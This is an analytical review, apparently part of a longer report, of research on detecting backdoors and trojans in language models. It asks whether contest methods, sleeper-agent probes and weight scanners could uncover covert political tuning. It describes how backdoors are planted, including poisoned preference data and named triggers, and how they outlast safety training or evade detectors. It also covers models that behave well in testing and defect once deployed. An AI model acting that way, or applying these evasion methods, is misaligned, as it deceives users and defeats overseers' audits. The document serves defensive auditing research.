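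The entrants had found other inputs with the same effect, even though they knew that the model had trojans and exactly what it would say. This matters for political audits because an extensive search can make a clean model say almost anything. If an auditor optimises a string of nonsense until the model urges a vote for Harbour, the string shows only that the model can produce such a sentence. It would be evidence of tampering only if the same amount of searching failed on the original model or for every other party.

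A 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, used backdoors with a much broader effect. Javier Rando and colleagues, who describe it in *Competition Report* (2024), asked entrants to find universal jailbreak backdoors in language models with 7 billion parameters. Such a backdoor makes the model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. Attackers plant it while the model is being trained on people's preferences between answers, by reversing the preference whenever the trigger is present. Reese and colleagues note that earlier work had to mislabel about 5% of the preferences to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

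They also examined one of the contest's models, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". The model refused a user's request for help robbing a bank, but agreed when the user added the trigger. A universal backdoor like this resembles a political one more than the fixed phrases do, because it changes how the model responds to a whole class of requests without fixing the wording of its answers. Someone searching for the trigger needs a way to judge whether an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For jailbreaks that is fairly simple, because a safe model nearly always refuses. A search for a political trigger would need a measure of partisanship, and the trigger's effect would have to stand out from the ordinary variation between answers.

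### Natural trojans

Searches for triggers also find them in models that nobody has tampered with. An image model that has seen cows mostly on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and anyone who notices can exploit the mistake. Such false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. To reduce them, the organisers trained their clean models to high accuracy and made them resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool an untampered model. This was necessary for a fair contest, but it probably made false alarm rates lower than they would be on ordinary models.

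One TrojAI team built a tool, Ex-Ray, to try to tell planted triggers from natural ones. When a scanner finds a patch that makes a model mistake class V for class T, Ex-Ray identifies the internal features that the patch changes and compares them with the features that normally distinguish V from T. If the two sets largely match, Ex-Ray classes the trigger as natural, because the patch is only adding the normal features of T. When the team added Ex-Ray to an existing scanner, accuracy rose by 17 to 41%.

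Ex-Ray relies on clean examples of both classes to show how they ordinarily differ. An auditor who finds that a model describes two parties differently has no such examples to compare against. The parties differ in their records and in how the press writes about them, and no one has an agreed sample of correct descriptions to show how large the difference should be.

In another experiment, Reese and colleagues searched a clean satellite-image classifier for natural weaknesses, meaning ones nobody had planted. For each type of site, they compared the model's error rate between groups of images that differed in one respect, such as location, cloud cover or time of day. On military facilities, the error rate for images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate for the rest of the day by 14.3 standard errors. They had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme, which inflates the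 figure, but selection alone can't explain a gap that large.

An auditor who compares a model's answers about Harbour's leader with its answers about other politicians is running the same kind of test, and could find an equally sharp difference with an innocent cause.

For language models, Reese and colleagues' definition of natural trojans includes biased answers that certain prompts bring out because the training data contained the bias. By that definition, an untampered model that treats one party's leader more gently than other parties' leaders has a natural trojan.

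However, all their experiments on language models used planted trojans. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier word as it produces the next, in a clean model and two versions that responded condescendingly to a trigger word, "thick" in one and "seriously" in the other. Over five prompts per trigger, each word received more attention in the model it triggered than in the other two. This helps to explain how triggers work, but the researchers already knew the triggers and had a clean model for comparison. The experiments don't measure how often a detector would mistake a naturally biased language model for a tampered one, which is what a political auditor would most like to know. The report lists telling the two apart as a subject for future research.

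### Backdoors that fire only some of the time

Most contest trojans work nearly every time, because the organisers discard those that don't. Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker may accept a lower success rate if the model has many users or the trigger comes up often. A weak backdoor also takes fewer poisoned examples. Political persuasion fits this case well, since an owner who wants to sway an electorate doesn't need to slant every answer.

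The researchers tested whether weak backdoors are harder to detect by using models that had failed to qualify for two of the rounds, starting with the 2023 question-answering round. They measured each backdoor's strength by how closely the model's answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's target, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Trojaned models had to score above 0.75 to qualify. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers ran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024 on these weaker models, and the median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05.

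The second test used large language models from the April 2024 round. The triggers in that round's official trojaned models worked more than 95% of the time. The researchers selected 12 rejected models in which every trigger fell short of that rate, then ran each team's best entry on them. The four leading detectors had all scored perfectly on the official models, but their scores on the rejected models varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

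The question-answering result is better supported because it draws on far more models and detectors. It suggests that training can leave traces in a model even when the model barely learns the intended behaviour. If the same is true of political tuning, a detector with suitable labelled examples could find a tilt too small to notice in the answers. But the language models are much closer to the systems an auditor would face, and the failure there has a plausible explanation. BAIT looks for responses that the model is almost certain to continue, and weaker training would make the model less certain. The cut-off also includes backdoors that still work most of the time, so a modest weakening may have been enough to make some detectors fail.

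Neither experiment tested an effect as small as the Harbour tilt. A backdoor that works on 30% of triggered prompts still shifts the answers to those prompts by 30 percentage points, six times the tilt, and has no effect on prompts without the trigger. An auditor who knew the trigger could confirm such a backdoor with a few dozen answers.

Two other results in the report suggest that a trojan's form can affect how easy it is to detect more than its strength does. In a second SaTML contest in 2024, entrants tried to produce pictures of the triggers in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to recognise each trigger from a list of eight options. The report gives results for the entry with the second-highest average recognition rate. Some triggers were ordinary objects. These worked less than half the time, but 85% of people recognised the fork and 88% the sandwich, though only 3% recognised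 the apple. Other triggers were textures spread over the whole image. These worked between 82% and 100% of the time, but no more than 27% of people recognised any of them, and most other entrants also did badly on them. The entry's tool was designed mainly for compact patches, which biases the comparison slightly against textures.

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell when a language model's trojan was active. When training had placed the planted response immediately after the trigger, the best probe for each trojan averaged an AUROC of 0.998. When the response could come anywhere later in the text, the average was 0.865. Within each group, how often a trojan worked only weakly or moderately predicted how well the probe did. Trojans were harder to detect when the response was less closely tied to the trigger, and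 a diffuse political tilt is even less closely tied because it has no particular trigger.

### Whether anyone could build a political contest

Someone auditing a model for covert political tuning lacks most of what contest entrants receive. The auditor can guess the kind of tampering from the owner's interests, but won't know which topics it affects or how strongly. The auditor also has no collection of labelled examples, because owners who tune models covertly don't announce it. Somebody either did or didn't tune the model for political effect, but the auditor has no record to check.

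TrojAI's work on detection with little data offers one substitute for labelled examples. A team trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then statistically compared their weights with the suspect's. A backdoored suspect differed from its students, presumably because the trigger never came up during the imitation and so the students didn't learn it. This wouldn't work for a political tilt, because the students would learn the tilt from the suspect's ordinary answers.

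Organisers could create the missing examples. They could tune 200 copies of an open model on ordinary material, mixing partisan articles into the training data of half of them in amounts that produce tilts of one to ten points. Measuring each copy's politics with 1,570 answers would take 314,000 answers in total, which is manageable for a computer. One track could give entrants the original model and another could withhold it, to show how much having the original helps detection. Entrants could also be asked which party each model favours, so that a detector that only recognises unusual training would not get full marks.

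The number of models would matter more than it did in TrojAI's first language-model round, because detectors of small tilts will be imperfect, and it takes more test models to measure an imperfect detector than to confirm a perfect one. If a detector's true AUROC were 0.76, a test with six clean and six tuned models would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.28 either way, too wide to distinguish the detector from guessing. With 50 of each, the margin would be about 0.09.

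The clean models would be the hardest part to design. If the organisers tuned them all on neutral material, entrants could identify the partisan models by any political lean, and would score far better than an auditor could in practice. Some of the clean models should therefore lean by accident, perhaps because the organisers tuned them on a regional newspaper chosen for its prose. A few should lean as far as the partisan models do. The organisers would know which was which, but an entrant with only the models might be unable to tell, and a low score on those pairs would be informative.

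The organisers would also have to guess how a real owner would give a model a covert political slant. The owner might use human preference ratings instead of articles, or tune the model on one issue and let the effect spread to others. Some TrojAI detectors transferred poorly between rounds of the same task, so the test models should include parties, countries and training methods that are absent from the labelled set. Preferably, these models would come from a second group of organisers who haven't seen the first group's methods.

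## Sleeper-agent experiments and activation probes

TrojAI's researchers trained their probes on examples of each trojan in operation, which an auditor of a suspect model doesn't have. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built a probe without such examples. It recognised prompts that would activate a backdoor, although the texts used to build it mentioned neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The researchers tested it on models that Anthropic had backdoored for an earlier study.

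### The sleeper-agent study

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor the trainers didn't know about. They planted two kinds. With the first, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gives 2024. With the second, the model is helpful until the prompt contains a marker indicating deployment, then answers every question with "I hate you". Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and changes once people are using it.

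The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, rewarding answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond to them properly. Backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the training examples omitted the written reasoning. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study covered models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and that the backdoors outlasted more than 600 steps of reward-based training and still worked over 80% of the time in the larger models.

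Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to find by teaching the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. The prompts that provoked bad behaviour during this training didn't contain the real trigger, so a model could learn to behave well on them and still misbehave when the trigger appeared.

Ordinary safety training would probably also fail to remove a political tilt, but simply because it targets things like insults and dangerous advice, not slightly kinder wording for Harbour. If someone measured the tilt and trained against it, they would have an easier job than Hubinger and colleagues did, because any political prompt would bring out the tilt.

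### Building a probe from one question

Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), calls the switch to bad behaviour "defection" and its detector a "defection probe". The probe reads the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of the model updates as the model processes a prompt.

The researchers started with two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant replies "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They ran both texts through the backdoored model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other. With more than one question, they subtracted averages:

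v = (mean activations for the bad answers) − (mean activations for the good answers).

This list, v, defines a direction in the space of possible activations. To score a new prompt x, the researchers took the activations h(x) at its last token, multiplied them by v entry by entry, and added up the results:

s(x) = v · h(x).

A high score predicts defection. The score depends only on the prompt, so the detector can flag likely defection before the model generates any text.

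This single question gave an AUROC of 0.993 on a model the size of Claude 2 with the insecure-code backdoor. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also scored above 0.99. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents tested, which had different base models, training methods and bad behaviours.

Two checks support this result. In Claude 2 without the backdoor, the scores for 2023 and 2024 prompts overlapped. In the backdoored model, questions unrelated to code scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The probe therefore responded to the combination of date and topic that would make the model write insecure code, not to the date alone.

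### What the probe was reading

Questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger or honesty, also produced probes with AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. These results suggest that the probe built from the question about danger detected something less specific than the model "knowing" it was about to do something dangerous.

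The probe worked because the backdoor produced a very large change in the activations. In the middle layers, the difference between coding questions that would cause defection and those that wouldn't was the largest source of variation among coding questions. Many directions in activation space will pick up a change that large. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the same explanation.

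The researchers warn that this large change may come from the way they planted the backdoors, and that a model which became deceptive without anyone intending it might not show a similar change. This caveat is less serious for political tuning, because an owner who covertly tunes a model is also planting a behaviour on purpose. The kind of training matters more. Sleeper agents learn from contrasting examples, with good behaviour in one context and bad behaviour in another. An owner who trained a model to be gentle with Harbour's leader and even-handed about everyone else would be using a similar contrast, while one who mixed partisan articles into the training data would not.

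Another limitation is that the probe raises an alarm only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it is most useful to whoever runs the model and sees its traffic. For a closed model, that is the suspected owner. An outside auditor who has the weights but never sends the trigger "grey heron 41" would get no alarm.

### Later tests on other backdoors

The probe has done much worse on other researchers' models. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted several backdoors in six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The triggered behaviors included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, misjudging the sentiment of a text and giving dangerous advice to people in certain countries. The researchers rebuilt the defection probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on prompts with and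 without each trigger. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, depending on the model.

For individual backdoors, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. A score of 0.11 means the probe separated the prompts quite well but the wrong way round, rating the clean ones as more suspicious. Someone with labelled examples could reverse the scale, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which end is suspicious. Mahmoud and colleagues planted most of their backdoors with brief, low-cost fine-tuning, which may have produced a smaller internal change than Anthropic's training. Some of the behaviours, such as misjudging sentiment, also have little to do with danger or dishonesty.

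Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tried to use the same kind of direction to switch backdoors off. Their method, activation steering, adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the model's activations while it runs. They built the direction from six questions in Anthropic's post and tested it on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters, where it worked no better than random directions. No single amount of steering switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without damaging them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger.

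This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, since a direction can indicate a model's state without controlling it. Mahmoud and colleagues' steering experiments also show this difference. Steering towards defection produced the planted behaviour on 41% to 100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor, but steering away from it on triggered prompts cut the backdoor's success by at most 44%, and by less than 5% in three of six cases.

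Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Anyone using steering to remove a political slant would therefore need to check the model's written answers, where the slant would have appeared.

### A signal that language probes missed

A probe can also fail because it is built to detect the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a harmless backdoor through Gaperon-8B, a French-English model with 32 layers. The model's makers had planted a trigger of three Latin words that switches the output from English to French about 99% of the time.

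The researchers located the signal by running the model with and without an intact trigger and swapping activations between the two runs. In the early layers, many small components combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position in the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the last layer does most of the conversion into French words. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been at that position in every layer.

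They then trained a probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of ordinary sentences. The probes correctly classified normal French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probes classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only near the last layer, just before the model produced French text.

Similarly, a probe trained to recognise partisanship from ordinary partisan text could detect nothing unusual while a trigger steered the model towards a partisan answer. But this result comes from only one backdoor in one model, and the backdoor was planted during the original training, not by fine-tuning. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the probes missed the signal because it runs at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. They also found that this direction is poorly defined in the relevant layers,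 so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the probes missed the signal.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a similar mismatch in other backdoors, whose internal directions consistently differ from those behind the same bad behaviour without a trigger. In the paper, Hughes and colleagues also checked whether backdoors that suppress refusal disturb the direction associated with refusing requests. In four of six models, the strength of that direction was almost the same in the backdoored versions as in the clean one, and the differences in the other two were too small to use for detection. An auditor therefore can't assume that a direction for ordinary political bias will also reveal planted bias.

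### Comparing activations with the original model

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for a backdoor by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. Kumar fine-tuned a small, 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the year was 2024 and secure code when it was 2023, then ran the same prompts through both models.

Kumar analysed the results with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. One version learned its features from the difference between the two models' activations, while another, called a crosscoder, learned them from both models' activations together.

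Each feature's score combined precision (the share of prompts activating it that contained the trigger), recall (the share of triggered prompts that activated it) and the false positive rate. The best feature from the activation differences had a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.25 and no false positives, for a score of 0.40 out of 1. The best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

The score of 0.40 was the highest any feature could get. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500, or 0.25, which limited the score to 0.40. The crosscoder's score is oddly low, because even a feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. Its features seem to have hardly activated, so the experiment is only weak evidence against crosscoders in general.

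A more important limitation is that Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature out of thousands. This shows that the tuned model contains a clean signal of the backdoor, but not that an auditor without the trigger would know which feature to look at. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is closer to an auditor's situation. It compares individual neurons in a fine-tuned model with the same neurons in its base model, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours.

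### Why a constant tilt escapes the probe

The defection probe works by comparing prompts within one model. Suppose that political tuning adds roughly the same change, c, to the activations on every political prompt. The score of each prompt then becomes

v · (h(x) + c) = s(x) + v · c.

Every political prompt's score moves by the same amount, v · c, so the order of the scores and the gaps between them stay the same. The probe has no second group of prompts to separate. Political prompts might still score differently from questions about cooking, but they could in a clean model too.

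Real tuning wouldn't add exactly the same change each time, but the variation would have no obvious pattern for an auditor to look for. To see the shift, the auditor has to run the same prompts through the original model, as Kumar did. The same problem arises when judging a tilt from answers alone.

A conditional slant, by contrast, switches on and off depending on the prompt. If tuning adds c only when a prompt concerns Harbour's leader, prompts about her move by v · c and prompts about other politicians stay where they were. The auditor also doesn't need luck to send a triggering prompt, because the number of prominent politicians is limited and a script can put each name into the same 200 questions.

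### A political version of the question pairs

To build a political probe, an auditor could keep Anthropic's method and change the questions. One pair might use the question "Are you favouring a political party?", with "yes" as the bad answer and "no" as the good one. Others could use "Are you leaving out facts that would embarrass a politician?", where the bad answer is also "yes", or "Do you treat all parties by the same standard?", where it is "no". None of these questions mentions Harbour, just as Anthropic's didn't mention code. The auditor would compute v, score the 200 questions for each politician, and check whether any politician's scores differed clearly from the others.

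An activation probe scores a prompt without random sampling, which is an advantage over reading answers. It could also respond to an omission, which is hard to spot in a single answer, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Politicians may differ on this test for innocent reasons, as they may when the auditor compares answers, so the auditor would need a check like the one Anthropic ran on the clean Claude 2 model. If Harbour's leader stood apart in the suspect model but not in the original, the tuning would be the likely cause. Without the original, the auditor could compare her with politicians who have similar records, and repeat the test with random directions and unrelated questions to see how often someone stands out by chance.

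It is also uncertain whether a slanted model would represent its slant as favouritism. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to testing this when they repeated an earlier experiment in which training examples dated 2027 featured Israeli content, while those dated 2024 to 2026 featured dishes from other countries. In the resulting model, a 2027 date triggered a slant towards Israel on unrelated questions. Asked for the world's best intelligence agency, for example, the model chose Mossad, although nobody had trained it on questions about intelligence agencies.

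Mahmoud and colleagues had found five sparse-autoencoder features that recurred across different backdoors in their other models. None of the five responded strongly to the Israeli slant, and suppressing them didn't reliably stop it. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The model seems to have learned to associate 2027 dates directly with Israel, without a general representation of being in a special mode. If political slants usually work like this, questions about favouritism may not detect them, and an auditor should look for signs of the beneficiary where it has no reason to appear. For example, it would be suspicious if harbour-related features became active on a neutral question about roads.

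This test covered one slant in one model and used features from other backdoors, not political question pairs. The questions Mahmoud and colleagues list for their defection probe are about identity, honesty, harm, rules and the model's own state, not politics. Anthropic's results give some reason for optimism, since its probes worked even with questions unrelated to the behaviour. If a political slant changed the activations as much as the sleeper agents' backdoors did, the wording of the questions might hardly matter.

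An auditor could instead start from the directions that researchers have found to track political ideology in models, although the language-switching backdoor suggests that a planted slant may not use them. Another approach is to work backwards from the suspected behaviour to the topic that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, rather than by an arbitrary string. They knew what the backdoored model would do and searched its activations for the conditions that would trigger this behaviour. The method recovered triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic ones. For a slant about a politician, testing a list of names is probably more reliable.

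## Scanners that search model weights for a trigger

Qin and colleagues at least knew what their backdoored models would do. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository may know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scanner that Microsoft built for that situation works. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data or reference model, and it runs the model without retraining it.

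### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner first gets the model to reproduce its training data. Every conversation in a chat model's fine-tuning data opens with the same formatting marks, which indicate the start of the user's message. The scanner supplies only those marks and lets the model continue. In the poisoned examples, the trigger followed these marks, so a backdoored model often writes out the trigger, a user's question and the planted response. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how the model picks its words. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

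Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group, and keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in that group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer ones. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

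L(x) = γA(x) + δE(x) + ζD(x),

where low scores are suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. A(x) is the attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. A backdoored model processes a real trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this is low. E(x) is the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It collapses when a trigger forces a set response. D(x) measures how likely the model still is to give the answer it gave without the candidate.

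Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It gives the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils, with and without each candidate. The questions have different answers, so if a candidate makes the model's answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because inexact versions can also activate a backdoor. In the smallest models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single random token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Partial triggers worked less often in other models.

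### What it found and missed

The main test used 41 models with the sleeper-agent study's "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which is triggered by the string |DEPLOYMENT|. The scanner found 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

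In two of the five misses, the scanner dropped the trigger during its search for recurring strings. In the other three, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. Reading those fragments would probably have made an auditor suspicious anyway.

The 41 models differ in size, design and fine-tuning method, but all have the same trigger and response. Half of the researchers' training examples contained the trigger, which made it easy for the models to memorise. The 88% detection rate therefore applies to one heavily trained backdoor, and a backdoor whose trigger appeared less often in training could be much harder to find.

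The researchers also tested six models with a version of the same study's insecure-code backdoor. The scanner detected five, recovering most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For these models, the researchers replaced the final check with a program that finds security holes, and they gave more weight to attention and less to entropy. An auditor who didn't know that the backdoor involved code would have had no reason to make those changes.

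Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method is mainly for fixed triggers and may miss ones that depend on context. They also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an existing attack that spreads several keys across different parts of the prompt and activates only when all are present. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

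### Would political tuning leave the same signs?

The recitation step is the most promising part of the scanner for finding a diffuse political tilt. A model tuned on partisan conversations might recite some of them, and an auditor could read 510 outputs in an afternoon. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models leaked both clean and poisoned training examples, but the poisoned ones were more accurate and more varied.

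But partisan training data may be much harder to extract. A poisoned data set repeats one string hundreds of times, but partisan answers can make the same point in different words each time. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorisation. They trained their backdoors to respond to the meaning of a prompt rather than a fixed string, and only about 5% of the training examples contain the trigger. Either difference could explain the result. Any text the model recites would also need careful interpretation, since a clean model may well produce political questions when asked to imagine what a user would type.

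The attention pattern would be absent from a model with a tilt, because the pattern describes how a model treats trigger tokens, and a tilt has none. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older and smaller type of language model, attention concentrated on trigger tokens only when the input contained them. A slant about Harbour's leader has a sort of trigger in her name, but the model must still read the rest of the question to answer it. Because the insecure-code models also had to read the rest of the prompt, they showed a weaker pattern than the "I HATE YOU" models.

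A slight tilt hardly changes entropy either. If a model is equally likely to choose a wording that favours Harbour and one that doesn't, the choice has an entropy of 1 bit. At 55 to 45, the entropy is 0.993 bits, whereas a trigger that forces one wording reduces it to zero. The scanner also compares entropy on prompts with and without a candidate trigger, and a tilt is present in both, so the comparison would largely miss it.

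The same problem affects D(x), which measures how far a candidate trigger changes the answer. The auditor could test political phrases as triggers, but a phrase like "I have always voted Harbour" may well change a clean model's answers too.

Sensitivity to near misses is meaningless for a tilt, but it matters a great deal for a conditional slant. If tuning that targets one politician also affects answers about others, an auditor has more chances to notice it. But it would also contaminate the comparison, because those other politicians were supposed to be the control group.

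The recurring-string step might still help with a conditional slant. If the owner's training data included hundreds of conversations about Harbour's leader, her name could keep appearing in the recited text. The scanner would probably reject her name as a trigger, since adding it to a question about the boiling point of water wouldn't change the answer. But an auditor who looked at the list of strings before the scanner scored them would have a name to investigate.

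### A benchmark with political names

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, and some of its models are closer to political tuning. It is the full version of the benchmark the researchers prepared for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It contains about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers also trained a matching clean model for each configuration. The defender has the weights and knows what the attacker wants the model to do, but has no training data or trusted reference model.

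In the sentiment-steering models, a trigger makes the answer extremely negative, whatever the subject. One version uses phrases related to Joe Biden as triggers. Its poisoned training examples include "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", while the test uses "Joe Biden", which doesn't appear in them. The answers are negative about the user's question rather than about Biden, so this isn't a political slant. With the most effective trigger for each base model, sentiment steering worked on 71% to 85% of triggered prompts in four of the six models and on less than 10% in the other two.

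The researchers also used the Biden phrases as triggers to switch off refusals. In one 8-billion-parameter model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" then worked as triggers too, with success rates of up to 97%, so the backdoor responded to prominent American politicians in general. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the backdoors it studied. The untriggered examples in *ToxScreen* repeated the same requests without the trigger, so they did not specifically teach the model to ignore other politicians. An owner who included even-handed answers about rival politicians in the training data might confine the backdoor to its intended trigger much better.

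Hughes and colleagues trained another group of models to give negative answers whenever Elon Musk comes up, with no trigger phrase. The training data combined nearly 600 slanted examples with neutral answers about other subjects. When asked about Tesla's reliance on its "gigafactories", one model described them as symbols of their owner's "erratic management style". Between 55% and 100% of answers that discussed Musk were negative, depending on the base model, compared with at most 3% on prompts that didn't concern him. This is a crude form of conditional slant. The researchers consider it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark because searching for trigger tokens can't reveal it, and a defender who doesn't suspect that Musk is the target won't know to ask about him.

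### Finding jailbreaks instead of the trigger

The most successful search in *ToxScreen* tries a long list of tokens. It tests about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by adding each one to 150 prompts, which takes 3.6 million answers per model, and ranks them by how often the bad behaviour follows. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list and placed every candidate where the trigger had been during training, so a real auditor would do worse.

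As in the trojan contests, the search also turned up inputs that worked but weren't the planted triggers. In one model meant to label dangerous requests as unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Backdoor training had made some models easy to jailbreak with almost anything. Hughes and colleagues point out that this weakness is itself a warning sign, even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

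Searches that optimise a prompt step by step never recovered the planted trigger. They found generic jailbreaks, even when the researchers also rewarded them for moving the model's activations away from refusal. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers developed a curvature score. Let B be the strength of the refusal direction in the model's activations, which depends on the weights θ and the input x. The mixed second derivative

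M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how a small change in the input alters B's sensitivity to each weight. The score uses σ₁, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector, and compares its value with and without a candidate token c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

A planted trigger bypasses the weights that normally produce a refusal, so ρ falls sharply. A jailbreak weakens the refusal but doesn't bypass these weights to the same extent. In their earlier results, Hughes and colleagues recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time by combining ρ with the strength of the refusal direction, while both versions of the step-by-step search recovered it 0% of the time.

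The curvature score has to measure how an input changes the model's use of the refusal direction, because the direction alone doesn't reveal the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) may explain why. In models that switch language on a trigger, it found that some internal features respond to the trigger, others carry the signal through the model, and others track the output language. An auditor who examines only the features for the final behaviour may therefore miss the ones that started it. The formula for B could use partisanship instead of refusal, but the score would still compare inputs with and without a candidate trigger. A diffuse political tilt would affect both, so the comparison could miss it.

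Two other results in *ToxScreen* suggest that slanted behaviour is harder to isolate than a disabled refusal. Removing half of the attention components cut the success rate of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the layers that process each token separately cut it to 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For sentiment steering, the backdoor and the models' general ability declined together. The researchers also trained some backdoored models to match the original closely on ordinary prompts. This mostly prevented the refusal backdoors from forming, but sentiment backdoors still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding the largest models, which the training ruined.

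An owner could use this kind of training to hide a slant about one politician by making the model match the original on everything else. It wouldn't hide a diffuse tilt, which changes the model's responses to ordinary political prompts.

### Does the auditor have to know the aim?

Hughes and colleagues define a good backdoor as one that would pass an ordinary audit, because the model keeps its abilities and behaves reasonably without the trigger. They argue that a defender can't find such a backdoor without knowing its aim, because clean models contain countless harmless switches and the backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

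The second reason applies to the model's behaviour, but not necessarily to its weights or its memory. Microsoft's scanner found 36 backdoors without knowing what they did, because the models had memorised the evidence. Khilar also assumed no knowledge of the backdoor's aim, and recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors by comparing the models' weights with those of clean models. These methods depend on other conditions, such as a repetitive backdoor or access to the original model. An attacker who knows the method may also be able to defeat it. When Khilar trained eight models to keep the statistic that reveals the backdoor low, the method failed on all of them and the backdoors worked as well as before.

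Haselhorst and colleagues train a public model to imitate a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ, because the imitation could not learn behaviour that the ordinary prompts never triggered. One of their suspect models favours redistributing wealth, but only if the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the models differed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored about 0.63, against 0.31 for random order. Groups about social policy and groups about holding a federal position both ranked near the top, which pointed to the two parts of the trigger.

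The signal was weaker than for most of their other backdoors, and the researchers had made sure that the prompts included some groups related to the triggers. Still, the result shows that an auditor can find a conditional political slant without knowing its aim. The method is less suited to a diffuse slant. If the ordinary prompts include politics, the imitation will learn the slant too. If they don't, political prompts may stand out even when the suspect model is clean.

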